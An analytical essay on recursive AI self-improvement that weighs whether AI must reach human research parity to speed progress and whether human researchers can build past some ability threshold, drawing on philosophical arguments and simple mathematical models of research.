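# Is there a minimum intelligence for AI research? Human-level ability as a threshold, and whether AI development needs more than researchers have

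## The two claims and what would tell them apart

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. It has begun in a modest form. The leading AI companies already use their own best models in their research, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, have put their names to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). People disagree about how far the process can go, partly because of two questions about intelligence. The first is whether an AI system has to be as good as a human researcher before its help makes much difference. The second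 is whether human researchers are good enough to get AI to that point, or past it.

The long search for faster ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, shows why such questions are hard to settle. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. The work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n raised to some power, and mathematicians have been trying to prove that the power can be smaller. The lowest power they had proved possible fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. The six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by 0.0024 in total, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

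A funder who wants to restart progress on the bound could pay for ten times as many mathematicians of the same ability, or for the same number of abler ones. If the next big drop requires trying many variations, more mathematicians of the same ability will be enough. If it requires an idea that no living mathematician is able to have, they won't find it, however many are hired. The bound may also already be close to the true value, in which case nobody can lower it much, though no one has ruled out a true value as low as 2. The record since 2010 is consistent with all three possibilities.

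### Parity and shortfall

The parity claim is that AI contributes little to its own progress until it matches human researchers, and that matching them makes progress much faster. An AI system reaches this point, called human parity in research, when it can do the whole work of a skilled AI researcher at the same quality and no greater cost. The definition includes cost because nobody will run a thousand AI researchers that each cost more than a person. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same test, which they call "R&D automatability", in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

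The argument for a jump at parity is mostly about copying. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". A company with an AI as capable as them could run thousands or millions of copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that the extra researchers build better AI, which does better research, and that this feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Someone could accept the point about copying but still doubt the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues complain that some writers, including I. J. Good in 1965, have treated full automation as sufficient for acceleration, though it may not be if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

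The other half of the parity claim, that AI adds little before parity, looks weaker. At the 2025 workshop, a successful machine learning researcher told Toner and colleagues that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another participant had used his company's internal tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. A defender of the parity claim can reply that AI speeds up only some of the work and people still do the rest at the old pace. Whether that reply holds depends on how much of the work is left to people.

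The shortfall claim is that some step towards more capable AI needs more intelligence than current human researchers have. Progress would then stall, meaning that serious effort would achieve little or nothing for a long time, until something smarter took the step. The claim is true only if there is an ability threshold, a level of intelligence below which no amount of extra effort, time or copies of the researcher solves the problem, and current researchers are below it.

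*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares discoveries to apples on a tree. A short robot picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person does, but once those are gone, running it for longer yields nothing more. Height stands for reach, the hardest discovery that a given researcher or AI system could make with unlimited effort. In the simplest version of the model, people can reach every apple. According to the shortfall claim, some useful apples are too high for people as well.

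The two claims are in tension. If a step is beyond human researchers, an AI that merely equals them may be unable to take it too, even with a million copies working on it. Both claims could be true in a weaker sense if AI that reaches parity quickly finds everything people would have found eventually, and progress then stalls. Much depends on whether speed and numbers can make up for limited ability.

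### Quality against quantity

If a team has a one in a hundred chance of making a certain discovery in any given year, it has about a two in three chance of working for forty years without success. An observer could easily conclude that the problem was beyond the team's ability. Yet if a thousand such teams worked independently, at least one would almost certainly succeed within a year. If each team's chance were exactly zero, adding more teams would not help. A stall in human research is therefore weak evidence for an ability threshold, because a very small chance and no chance look the same until there are many more attempts.

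Copies of one AI model are a poor substitute for independent teams, though, because they share their training and presumably many blind spots. They also have to recognise a discovery when they make one. It is easy to tell that a program runs faster, but much harder to tell that a line of research is promising. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026 that an AI agent could improve a well-studied piece of code by the equivalent of one week to one month of professional work. A second run did not add the same gain again.

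Cunningham and colleagues measure AI research labour as the computing power spent running the AI, multiplied by a term for its capability, so greater capability can substitute for more copies. With the estimates they cite, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, is equivalent to about 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be equivalent to between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. The range is wide because the estimates combine two studies of different tasks and model generations.

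A bigger problem here is that this formula gives every model, however weak, a research output above zero, so enough copies of any model add up to any amount of research. Anyone who reasons with the formula therefore assumes that the shortfall claim is false.

Steve Newman, in *Intermediate Superintelligence*, imagines a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein working on a single project. He expects that many of them would spend their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. But AIs don't tire, and a team of them can copy its one expert instead of waiting for them. He thinks advantages like these might make AIs several times as productive as people of equal intelligence. That would speed up work on problems that researchers could solve given enough time, but it wouldn't obviously help with problems beyond their ability.

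### Where a missing step could lie

Suppose that the shortfall claim is right. For a forecast, it matters a great deal where the missing step lies.

The limit on what people can build unaided could lie below human parity. If so, they would never build a human-level AI researcher without help, and the trends would rise for a while, then flatten while people were still doing the important part of the research. Any date for parity based on extending a trend line would be too early, perhaps by decades. A forecaster would have to look for ways around the limit, such as using much more computing power with existing methods or copying the brain more closely. People working with AI might also get further than either would alone, even if the AI is weaker overall, so long as it is stronger in some respects. This possibility matters because AI researchers already work with AI.

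It could also be the last step to parity. If so, AI would take over all of research except some part, such as choosing what to investigate, that nobody can build a system to do well. Toner and colleagues describe a similar case as the "Amdahl's law" model, after a rule in computer science about speeding up only part of a process. If people must still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. We would then expect research to speed up greatly but only to a limit, and forecasters to keep pushing back the date of parity even while AI's test scores look good.

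The step may instead lie above parity. In that case, AI matches people, companies run it in huge numbers, and progress surges, then stalls at roughly the level of the best human researchers. For a while the parity claim would look entirely right. Research labour would become cheap and plentiful, with large effects on the economy, but the far-superhuman systems that many people expect to follow would not arrive on schedule. This is the case where having more researchers is most likely to overcome the obstacle, because the AI researchers would put far more work into it than people ever could. They would also have trouble knowing what had stopped them, since failing to find a better design doesn't show whether one exists.

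### Four relations between intelligence and progress

Behind these scenarios are four different ideas of how research output depends on ability.

With **smooth returns**, each gain in ability brings some gain in progress, and no level of ability is special. A graph of progress would therefore show nothing unusual when AI reached human parity.

With a **steep rise at one level**, ability counts for little below that level and for a lot just above it. Newman thinks single tasks often behave this way. A weaker worker might plan twice as many steps and take twice as long on each, so the job takes four times as long, and a harder job may not get done at all. A small gain in ability can make a task that was out of reach straightforward. But research contains thousands of tasks, and their steep rises presumably come at different levels. If the tasks' contributions add up, total progress rises smoothly.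 If progress needs every task, it stays slow until AI can do the last one, and the steep rise comes at parity. The parity claim therefore seems to depend mainly on whether progress needs every task.

A **hard minimum** is an ability threshold in the strict sense. Below it the output is zero, at any price.

A **feedback threshold** is the point at which each gain in AI capability produces a larger further gain, at whatever level of ability this happens. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), it depends on how much a gain in capability raises research productivity, how fast further improvements get harder, and how long a gain takes to improve research. Human-level ability is not one of the model's factors. Cunningham and Shetty likewise point out that models in which AI only assists people can still predict explosive growth. So AI could cross a feedback threshold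 before it reaches human-level ability, long after, or never. People who talk of "the threshold" for an intelligence explosion often mean a feedback threshold but argue as though they had shown a steep rise at human level.

### What AI research runs on

Much of AI research consists of proposing a change to how a model works or learns, writing the code, training small models with and without the change, and trying again at a larger size if the result holds up. Toner and colleagues divide the work between research scientists, who come up with the hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get resources, and research engineers, who write and debug the code, keep experiments running and assemble datasets.

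Progress comes both from better software of this kind and from greater scale. Forethought cites OpenAI's GPT-3, which was basically a larger GPT-2 trained with more compute (the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems). GPT-3 could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent.

Laboratories also need compute to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. So a laboratory needs people, ideas, experiments, compute and data, and a shortage of any of them can be mistaken for a shortage of intelligence.

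Some improvements help only in large models, so a team that can't afford to test an idea at that scale sees no gain and drops it. Later, the team seems to have lacked the insight when it actually lacked compute. A shortage of data can also be mistaken for a lack of intelligence. The Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan argues that a system may reason flawlessly and still make no progress because it lacks facts about the world that only observation supplies. Davidson replies in Transformer that AI companies produce the relevant data themselves, since it consists largely of examples of people doing AI research. Experiments take time as well as compute, and a training run that takes months would take a genius just as long. A field with too few people also leaves easy things undone.

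Ideas can run out however capable the researchers are. For example, if a program already runs at half the speed its chip allows, nobody can more than double its speed on that chip.

The Hutter Prize, for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia, shows that stalled progress can have several possible causes at once. METR found that the prize's leaderboard has not changed since October 2023. The contestants may have reached the limit of their ability. But the rules also confine them to a single ordinary processor with a time limit and no graphics chips, and there is a limit to how small the file can get.

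The parity claim faces the same problem. If a lack of compute holds research back, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for it. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, expects automated research effort alone to be useful but not to drive enormous progress. Davidson, who takes the software explosion seriously, calls limited compute "the strongest objection" to it.

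### Observations that would favour each relation

The cleanest test would change the researchers' ability and hold everything else fixed. Instead of costly experiments inside the companies, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To address the question here, the survey would also need to ask about having the same number of researchers, but more able ones. A manager who expected little from doubling the team or the compute, but a great deal from more able researchers, would be describing either a steep rise in progress with ability or a hard minimum.

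| Relation | What would favour it | What else could produce the same observation |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth returns | Each gain in AI ability adds a similar proportion to research output, before and after parity | Many small thresholds at scattered levels |
| Steep rise at one level | Output barely moves over several model generations, then jumps with one | A sudden increase in spending, or better tools around the model |
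| Hard minimum | Many more people, years and machines achieve nothing; then an abler person or system succeeds with no more resources | New data or a borrowed technique that arrived in the meantime |
| Feedback threshold | Gains grow from one generation to the next while human labour and compute stay fixed | Growth in compute or staff that outsiders cannot see |

Smooth overall progress is weaker evidence for smooth returns than it seems. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new model to solve the problems within its reach and then stop. They still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives AI new problems to work on.

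Uneven progress is also hard to interpret. Reported security flaws in the networking program cURL rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, while none of the seven optimisation problems that METR tracked showed a clear acceleration. AI may be better at finding bugs than at optimisation, but METR's other possible explanations include heavier spending on the search for flaws and secrecy at AI companies about improvements to their own algorithms.

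Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question in advance, because each side can explain the other's evidence in its own terms. They give the example of AI models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expect a plateau could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect an explosion could blame poor software around the model. When AI takes over another research task, people who expect an explosion can count it as evidence for their view, and people who expect a plateau can say that the task was unusually easy to specify and check.

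## Arguments from principle about minds that build better minds

Decades before anyone could test an AI system on research, mathematicians and philosophers tried to work out by reasoning alone whether a thing can make something better than itself. Several concluded that it can, but only above a certain level. They had different levels in mind, most of which have little to do with how intelligent human researchers are.

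### Von Neumann's critical size

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann started from two observations that seem to contradict each other. The first is that a machine that builds another machine must be the more complicated of the two, as machine tools are, because it has to hold a complete description of the other machine and instructions for building it. Complexity should therefore fall with every generation. The second is that living things have descended from far simpler ancestors.

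He gave the argument in a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The recording no longer exists, and his editor, Arthur Burks, had to rebuild much of the text from a poor typescript and other people's notes, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

Von Neumann's solution was a minimum number of parts, below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. A machine above the minimum can build others at least as complicated as itself, and if they do the same, the process can become "explosive". For parts about as simple as a switch or a rigid rod, he guessed the minimum was in the millions. He admitted he had no proper definition of complication, but he meant roughly how difficult and involved a machine's operations are. He thought something like the claim would hold even if complication meant just the number of parts.

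To show that building needn't mean decline, he designed a machine that copies itself. It floats among loose parts. Its constructor reads a description from a tape and builds whatever the tape describes, using up the tape as it goes. Its copier turns one tape into two. A controller runs the copier, then the constructor, then attaches the spare tape to the new machine and releases it. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the result is a second complete machine with its own tape. Because the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need another description inside it, and so on without end.

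So far the offspring is only as complicated as the parent. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, points out that copying was never the main goal, since crystals can do that. The separate description matters more because an accident can alter a part of the tape that the copying machinery doesn't depend on. The next machine then differs from its parent and passes the difference on, so natural selection can build up complexity over many generations.

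The extra complexity therefore comes from accidents and the survival of some of the results. None of the machines designs its successor or can tell whether the successor is an improvement. A bacterium is above the threshold by this standard. Von Neumann refuted the idea that a maker must be more complicated than what it makes, so that idea is not a reason to believe the shortfall claim. But he didn't show that a mind of a given ability can deliberately design a better one, which is what AI researchers are trying to do.

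Later work on self-reproducing systems made part of the idea exact. It gives each machine a generation rank, a number that reflects its ability to produce machines that can reproduce in turn. In most cases the rank falls from parent to offspring and never recovers. A line of machines avoids this decline if and only if the first machine's rank meets the von Neumann rank threshold. This implies a minimum amount of information needed to specify such a machine and a minimum length for its description in a given language. In one application, a simulated robot arm assembles another arm from its components. Small errors in placing the parts can grow from one generation to the next until reproduction fails, but if the arm senses and corrects its errors, the line can continue.

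This theorem is about keeping an ability across generations, and a line of perfect copies would satisfy it. It doesn't show that machines above the threshold will have offspring better than themselves, and it doesn't involve intelligence.

### Turing's pile and Good's machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles, an early kind of nuclear reactor, and ideas to the neutrons that enter them. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away. In a pile above the critical size, each neutron frees more than one other on average, and the disturbance keeps growing. Turing suggested that most human minds produce less than one new idea for each idea they receive, while a small proportion produce whole theories. Animal minds seemed to him well below the critical point, and he asked whether anyone could make a machine that was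 above it.

If each idea led to 0.9 others on average, a single idea would lead to about nine more before the chain ended. At 1.1, the chain could go on forever. A modest difference in ability could therefore decide whether progress dies out or keeps growing. Turing placed this feedback threshold inside the human range, above most people and below a few. But he offered it only as a simile and gave no way of counting ideas. It's also doubtful that the individual mind is the right unit, because each idea in a research field reaches many people, so the field could be above the threshold even if none of its members were.

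Most later writers start from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

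Good's argument assumes that the machine *far surpasses* people. The argument doesn't work if the machine only equals the best human designers, because such a machine can design what people can design, and the best thing they have designed so far may be the machine itself. To predict a jump in intelligence from a human-level machine, one has to add a premise about speed, cost or the number of copies, and Good's premises include none of these.

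Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a version in which the machine need only be somewhat better than people. A machine more intelligent than any human can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

But the humans who designed the machine were presumably a large community working over decades. A machine slightly cleverer than any one of them needn't be a better designer than all of them together. A million copies might be, but then the argument again depends on numbers as well as intelligence. Neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's version of it shows that people can build the first such machine.

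### Whether people can take the first step

Chalmers treats the step beyond human-level AI as a separate premise. He expects people to build AI of at least average human intelligence, and he expects that they or the AI will soon extend it to something more intelligent than any human. The extension depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He thinks ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would probably qualify. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, probably wouldn't on its own, because once the simulation matches the brain, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

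In this framework, the shortfall claim is an objection to the extension premise. It holds that even if minds more intelligent than ours are possible, people may be able to create intelligence only up to the human level. Chalmers grants that this is possible but sees little reason to expect it in advance.

He seems to think it would be an odd coincidence if the limit fell exactly at human level. That is fair, but it is a much weaker objection to a limit below human level or some way above it, and the shortfall claim needs only a limit somewhere. His own example also shows how a limit could fall at human level without coincidence. If copying people were the only method anyone could make work, researchers would reach human level and get stuck. A system that learned purely by imitating human work might get stuck there too.

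Chalmers also says the recursive process could begin far below human level, with a system that isn't very intelligent overall but can improve itself or design better successors. He isn't sure any such system exists, since humans are the clearest case of a mind that might be able to do this. But because one might exist, parity with humans has no special role in his argument.

Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, takes the shortfall more seriously. He cites an argument that self-improvement needs more than human ability to get started, which would be a Catch-22 for human builders. His own example is DNA, which he calls our source code. People have access to it but can't explain how it produces their intelligence, let alone improve it. So a machine at human level may not be clever enough either, and nobody knows how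 far above that level it would have to be. He repeats the point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

However, DNA is much harder to experiment on than AI code. A researcher can change a few lines of a training program and see the effect on a small model within hours or days. A change to a human embryo's genome would take about twenty years to show its effect on an adult's ability to do research, and hardly anyone would consider the experiment ethical. The failure to improve human intelligence may therefore reflect a lack of experiments more than a lack of intelligence. Yampolskiy partly concedes this, because his list of AI's advantages over people includes source code that, unlike DNA, is quick to modify.

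He also worries, more generally, that no mind can understand itself, because any mind able to understand more is also more complicated to understand. A squirrel, for example, can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. But a squirrel presumably can't understand a beetle's brain either, so the example may show only that squirrels can't understand any brain. AI researchers also don't have to understand themselves to build a better AI, and they can divide the work so that nobody has to understand the whole system.

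Yampolskiy sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose that a program can't solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which is a contradiction. The argument relies on counting everything that a program could ever lead to as something it can already do. By that standard, if people can build a machine that makes a discovery, they could already make the discovery themselves. The machine can still be useful, since it may find in a week what would have taken people a million years. But the shortfall claim then depends on whether people can build the first such machine.

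According to a related argument, a program can't output another of greater algorithmic complexity, which means, roughly, that the shortest description of the new program can't be much longer than that of the old one. This is true of a program that gets no outside input. Von Neumann's machines avoided this limit through random changes, and an AI system can avoid it by learning from data.

Colin McGinn, a philosopher of mind, gave the worry its most general form with his idea of cognitive closure. A kind of mind is closed to a truth if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to grasp that truth, much as no monkey will ever grasp what an electron is. McGinn used the idea to explain why people can't see how the brain produces consciousness. If human minds were also closed to the theory behind some crucial step in AI development, that would be an ability threshold in the strictest sense.

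It's hard to see how anyone could establish this. In any case, closure concerns understanding, and AI researchers need only build something that works, much as brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

### Three replies to the shortfall claim

The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure. In his view, people are universal explainers, so they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and memory. If he is right, other minds could surpass ours in speed and memory, but not in the range of things they could in principle understand.

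The Church–Turing thesis gives this view some support. Under the thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly the functions that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute. Yampolskiy (2017) gives this as the reason some experts think human-level intelligence is special, though he notes that people still dispute whether the thesis can be proved.

A person with enough patience could therefore carry out every step of a superintelligent program by hand. But they would first need the program, and the shortfall claim is about whether anyone can find it. A home computer is universal in the same sense if someone keeps adding memory, yet nobody expects it to make discoveries unaided. Deutsch's claim about explanation goes well beyond the thesis, and he has no comparable mathematics to support it.

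The exception for time and memory is also large. At one step a second, a person would need about 32,000 years to complete a trillion steps, which a modern chip can do in about a second. If a discovery required holding a thousand interacting facts in mind at once, people might never make it in practice, even though nothing about it was beyond human understanding. Deutsch's view would matter more after AI reaches human parity. AI researchers could run fast and have huge memories, so if time and memory are the only limits, no stall above parity should last very long.

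Toby Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about whether time can make up for ability. Walsh, a computer scientist who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, argues that speed alone doesn't bring more intelligence, so a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game. He admits that dogs may lack the necessary brain structures, and that the question is speculation until someone can simulate a dog accurately. If Walsh is right about the dog, a defender of universality has to explain what people have that dogs lack, and why nothing could surpass people the way people surpass dogs.

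A different reply is that evolution produced human intelligence without having any intelligence itself. Chalmers argues that if a process without foresight could do this, people should in principle be able to do it much faster by using their foresight. This is a serious problem for the strict form of the shortfall claim, at least up to human parity, because evolution should have failed if any step on the way required a minimum level of ability.

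Producing human-level intelligence could still take enormous time and resources. Evolution took billions of years and a vast number of organisms. Chalmers mentions, as possible objections, that it may have needed extraordinary luck or a history too complex for people to duplicate. It's hard to tell how much luck was involved, because only creatures on a planet where evolution succeeded can ask, and they would see one success whether the odds were one in two or one in a trillion. As far as anyone knows, evolution has also got no further than human intelligence, so it provides no example of progress beyond that level.

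Machine learning also replaces understanding with trial and error, but works much faster. Engineers choose a neural network's structure, a set of examples or tasks, and a measure of error, and then a program gradually adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the error. Nobody writes out the network's behaviour by hand, and the result may do things that none of its builders can explain. I. J. Good thought that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, but they may not need to if a search can find the machine. The same reply weakens McGinn's argument about closure and Yampolskiy's point about DNA, since both concern what people can understand.

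But someone still has to decide where to search. Yampolskiy describes an extreme case in which a computer checks every program up to a certain length and keeps one that it can prove is better. If such a program exists, this method will eventually find it, but the search would take far too much computation to ever run. There are about 10^301 programs exactly 1,000 bits long, and that is a tiny length for a program. Training works because the model's structure, the data and the measure of error narrow the possibilities enormously. Choosing those well is a large part of what AI researchers do, so the step that is too hard for them could be finding a better way to search.

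A search also needs a test of success. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave intelligently. This matters less in practice, because researchers only need to judge the programs they have built, on tasks they care about. His more practical point is that nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above the tester's own. This hardly matters in some fields, such as chess, where a weak player can easily tell that she has lost. But choosing a research direction has no such clear result, and a search for better judgement there could keep rewarding whatever impresses the human judges.

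So the evolution and search replies make a strict ability threshold below parity unlikely, but they don't establish how much compute or time the missing step would take. Someone who thinks progress will stall can still argue that people will need an impractical amount of trial and error. That claim is weaker, and computing power can overcome the obstacle it describes.

### From one improvement to many

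To argue that a machine somewhat more intelligent than people would lead to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence will have grown a hundredfold after 49 generations. If instead the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers gives these shrinking gains as an example of how the thesis could fail. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. It might make itself 20 per cent faster the first time it works on its own code, then 3 per cent faster, and after a few more rounds no faster at all.

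In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad objects that Chalmers supports the thesis with only one observation, that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad argues that this example comes from a single moment at the very beginning of a field, when all the easy discoveries were still available, and can't show that the same relation will hold through dozens of rounds of improvement. For comparison, world population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model had it reaching infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

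Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Walsh makes a similar objection, and Yampolskiy, who is more sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion, calls it probably the strongest that Walsh raises. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, but this works only for a system that is already superintelligent. Chalmers has a better answer. He drops the word "intelligence" and applies the argument to any ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming. The argument then needs evidence that this ability keeps increasing itself, and the example of Turing doesn't provide it because, as Thorstad says, it isn't obvious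 that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is less convincing. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers notes more generally that if his own argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. It would be more useful to measure how much research a system can do, which none of the five examples does.

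Thorstad's case is strongest against a long explosion that ends far above human level. He concedes that falling returns to research may do little to stop progress slightly beyond present knowledge, so a burst of progress around human level could still happen. Falling returns also don't always impose a limit. Yampolskiy points out that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number, even though each term is smaller than the last. However, it takes more than 10^43 terms to pass 100. None of this establishes an ability threshold, because in Thorstad's account more effort still helps, just less and less.

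### A threshold of introspection

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) draws on von Neumann to propose a new threshold. Zhang and colleagues observe that when language models revise their own answers, they tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and often get worse without outside feedback. They compare this to machines below von Neumann's critical size. They suggest that an AI system can keep improving itself without human help only if it has introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate its own operation and use the results to change itself. They stress that this definition does not involve consciousness.

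They describe a program of this kind using Kleene's recursion theorem, a result from the 1930s which guarantees that a program can work with a complete copy of its own code. The program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result, changes its code based on the score and then runs the new version. They prove that, in this formal model, a series of such changes can lead to any program. They also prove a converse, that a finite, self-contained program that can change every part of itself must hold a full description of itself, much like von Neumann's tape, and some means of reading it.

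But a program that can reach any other program can also reach all the worse ones. One of the supporting lemmas uses a procedure that goes through the possible pieces of code in order, regardless of their quality. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't guarantee better performance, and they prove that no general method can tell whether a change is an improvement. They present the threshold itself as a conjecture.

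The argument depends heavily on the condition that the program is self-contained. An AI agent at a company can edit the training code for its successor, run the company's tests and read the scores without a description of its own billions of numbers. Human researchers have improved AI a great deal without being able to inspect their own neurons. Zhang and colleagues would reply that such an agent isn't improving itself autonomously, because it still depends on outside support. That may be a fair use of the word, but research can speed up enormously without autonomy in this sense.

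This threshold requires a system to contain a certain kind of self-description, not to reach a level of intelligence. A program a few lines long can print its own source code, so a program could meet the requirement and still be useless at research. An AI system that matched human researchers could fail to meet it if it had no access to its own code.

Zhang and colleagues find that today's language models have only partial and unreliable self-knowledge. For instance, the studies they cite disagree about whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold is sharp. If it is gradual, a model with partial self-knowledge should already get some of the benefit, and self-improvement would not begin at any particular point.

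## Mathematical models of research ability and feedback

Anyone modeling research progress has to decide whether enough weak researchers can do the work of one strong researcher. In most published models of AI progress they can, because the equations include only the amount of research done. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, published in April 2026, is an exception, and it makes the shortfall claim precise enough to work out with numbers.

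### Discoveries out of reach

In the simplest version, the possible improvements to some piece of software lie at heights between 0 and 1. People can reach all of them. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can reach only those up to a height λ. Spending on people turns up the remaining discoveries at a rate r_H per dollar. Spending on agents does so at a rate r_A, but only below λ. If the discoveries lie evenly from bottom to top, and x_H and x_A are the total amounts spent on people and on agents, the share still undiscovered is

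λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the discoveries that both people and agents can make, and the second covers those that only people can make. Spending on agents doesn't appear in the second term, so no amount of it will help with those discoveries, which makes this an ability threshold in the strict sense.

Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that agents are ten times as fast per dollar. (These numbers, and those in the apple-picking examples that follow, are illustrations and do not come from Cunningham and Shetty.) With a budget that would let people find about 10 per cent of all discoveries, agents would find 32 per cent. With three times that budget, people would find 26 per cent and agents 48 per cent. They draw level at 50 per cent, when r_H·x is about 0.69, after which people pull ahead because the agents have run out of discoveries they can reach. With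 twenty times the original budget, people would find 86 per cent and agents still 50 per cent. So a company that compared the two on a small budget would reach the opposite conclusion from one that used a large budget.

The cheapest plan for a company is to start with agents and switch to people once people find more per dollar. In this example, that happens when the agents have found eight-ninths of the lower half. People will come across the rest while looking for harder things.

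The agents' work can also be measured in human labour. If only people have worked on the problem so far, a full run of agents with a reach of 0.5 halves the number of discoveries left, whatever that number was. People would need 0.69/r_H of labour to do the same. The equivalent is 2.3/r_H for agents with a reach of 0.9 and 4.6/r_H for agents with a reach of 0.99. A second run of the same agents adds nothing. Each new generation of agents therefore brings a one-off gain, after which people continue at their old rate, whereas in the usual models better AI speeds up research permanently.

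Cunningham and Shetty designed the model to fit early experiments in which agents quickly improved well-studied code and then stopped making progress. But they define a low discovery as one that an agent finds easy, so it's hard to say in advance how many of the remaining discoveries are low. They also assume that people can reach every discovery that agents can. This assumption matters for the shortfall claim because the missing step might be one that agents can take and people can't.

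### Agents that build taller agents

In the recursive version, the software that everyone is improving is the AI itself. Each generation of agents finds everything within its reach, and the reach of the next generation depends on how much people and agents have found so far:

λ(next) = β·max(0, a − ā)

Here a is the amount discovered, as a fraction of everything within human reach. Nobody can build a useful agent until a exceeds the minimum ā, and each further discovery then adds β to an agent's reach. Agents' reach can now exceed 1, the limit of human reach. There may be discoveries beyond that limit, in which case a can exceed 1 too.

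Suppose that ā is 0.3, that discoveries are as dense above height 1 as below it, and that people have already found everything they can, so a = 1. The table shows the reach of the next four generations of agents in three cases.

| Case | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.125 | 1.24 | 1.41 | Passes people and speeds up |
| β = 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Stalls below people |
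| β = 1.5, with no discoveries between 1.1 and 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.125 | 1.20 | 1.20 | Passes people, then stalls |

In the first case, each gain is 1.5 times the one before. In the second, the agents can't find anything that people haven't already found, so the next generation is no taller. Many discoveries remain above height 1, but neither people nor agents can reach them, even with a million copies of the agents running.

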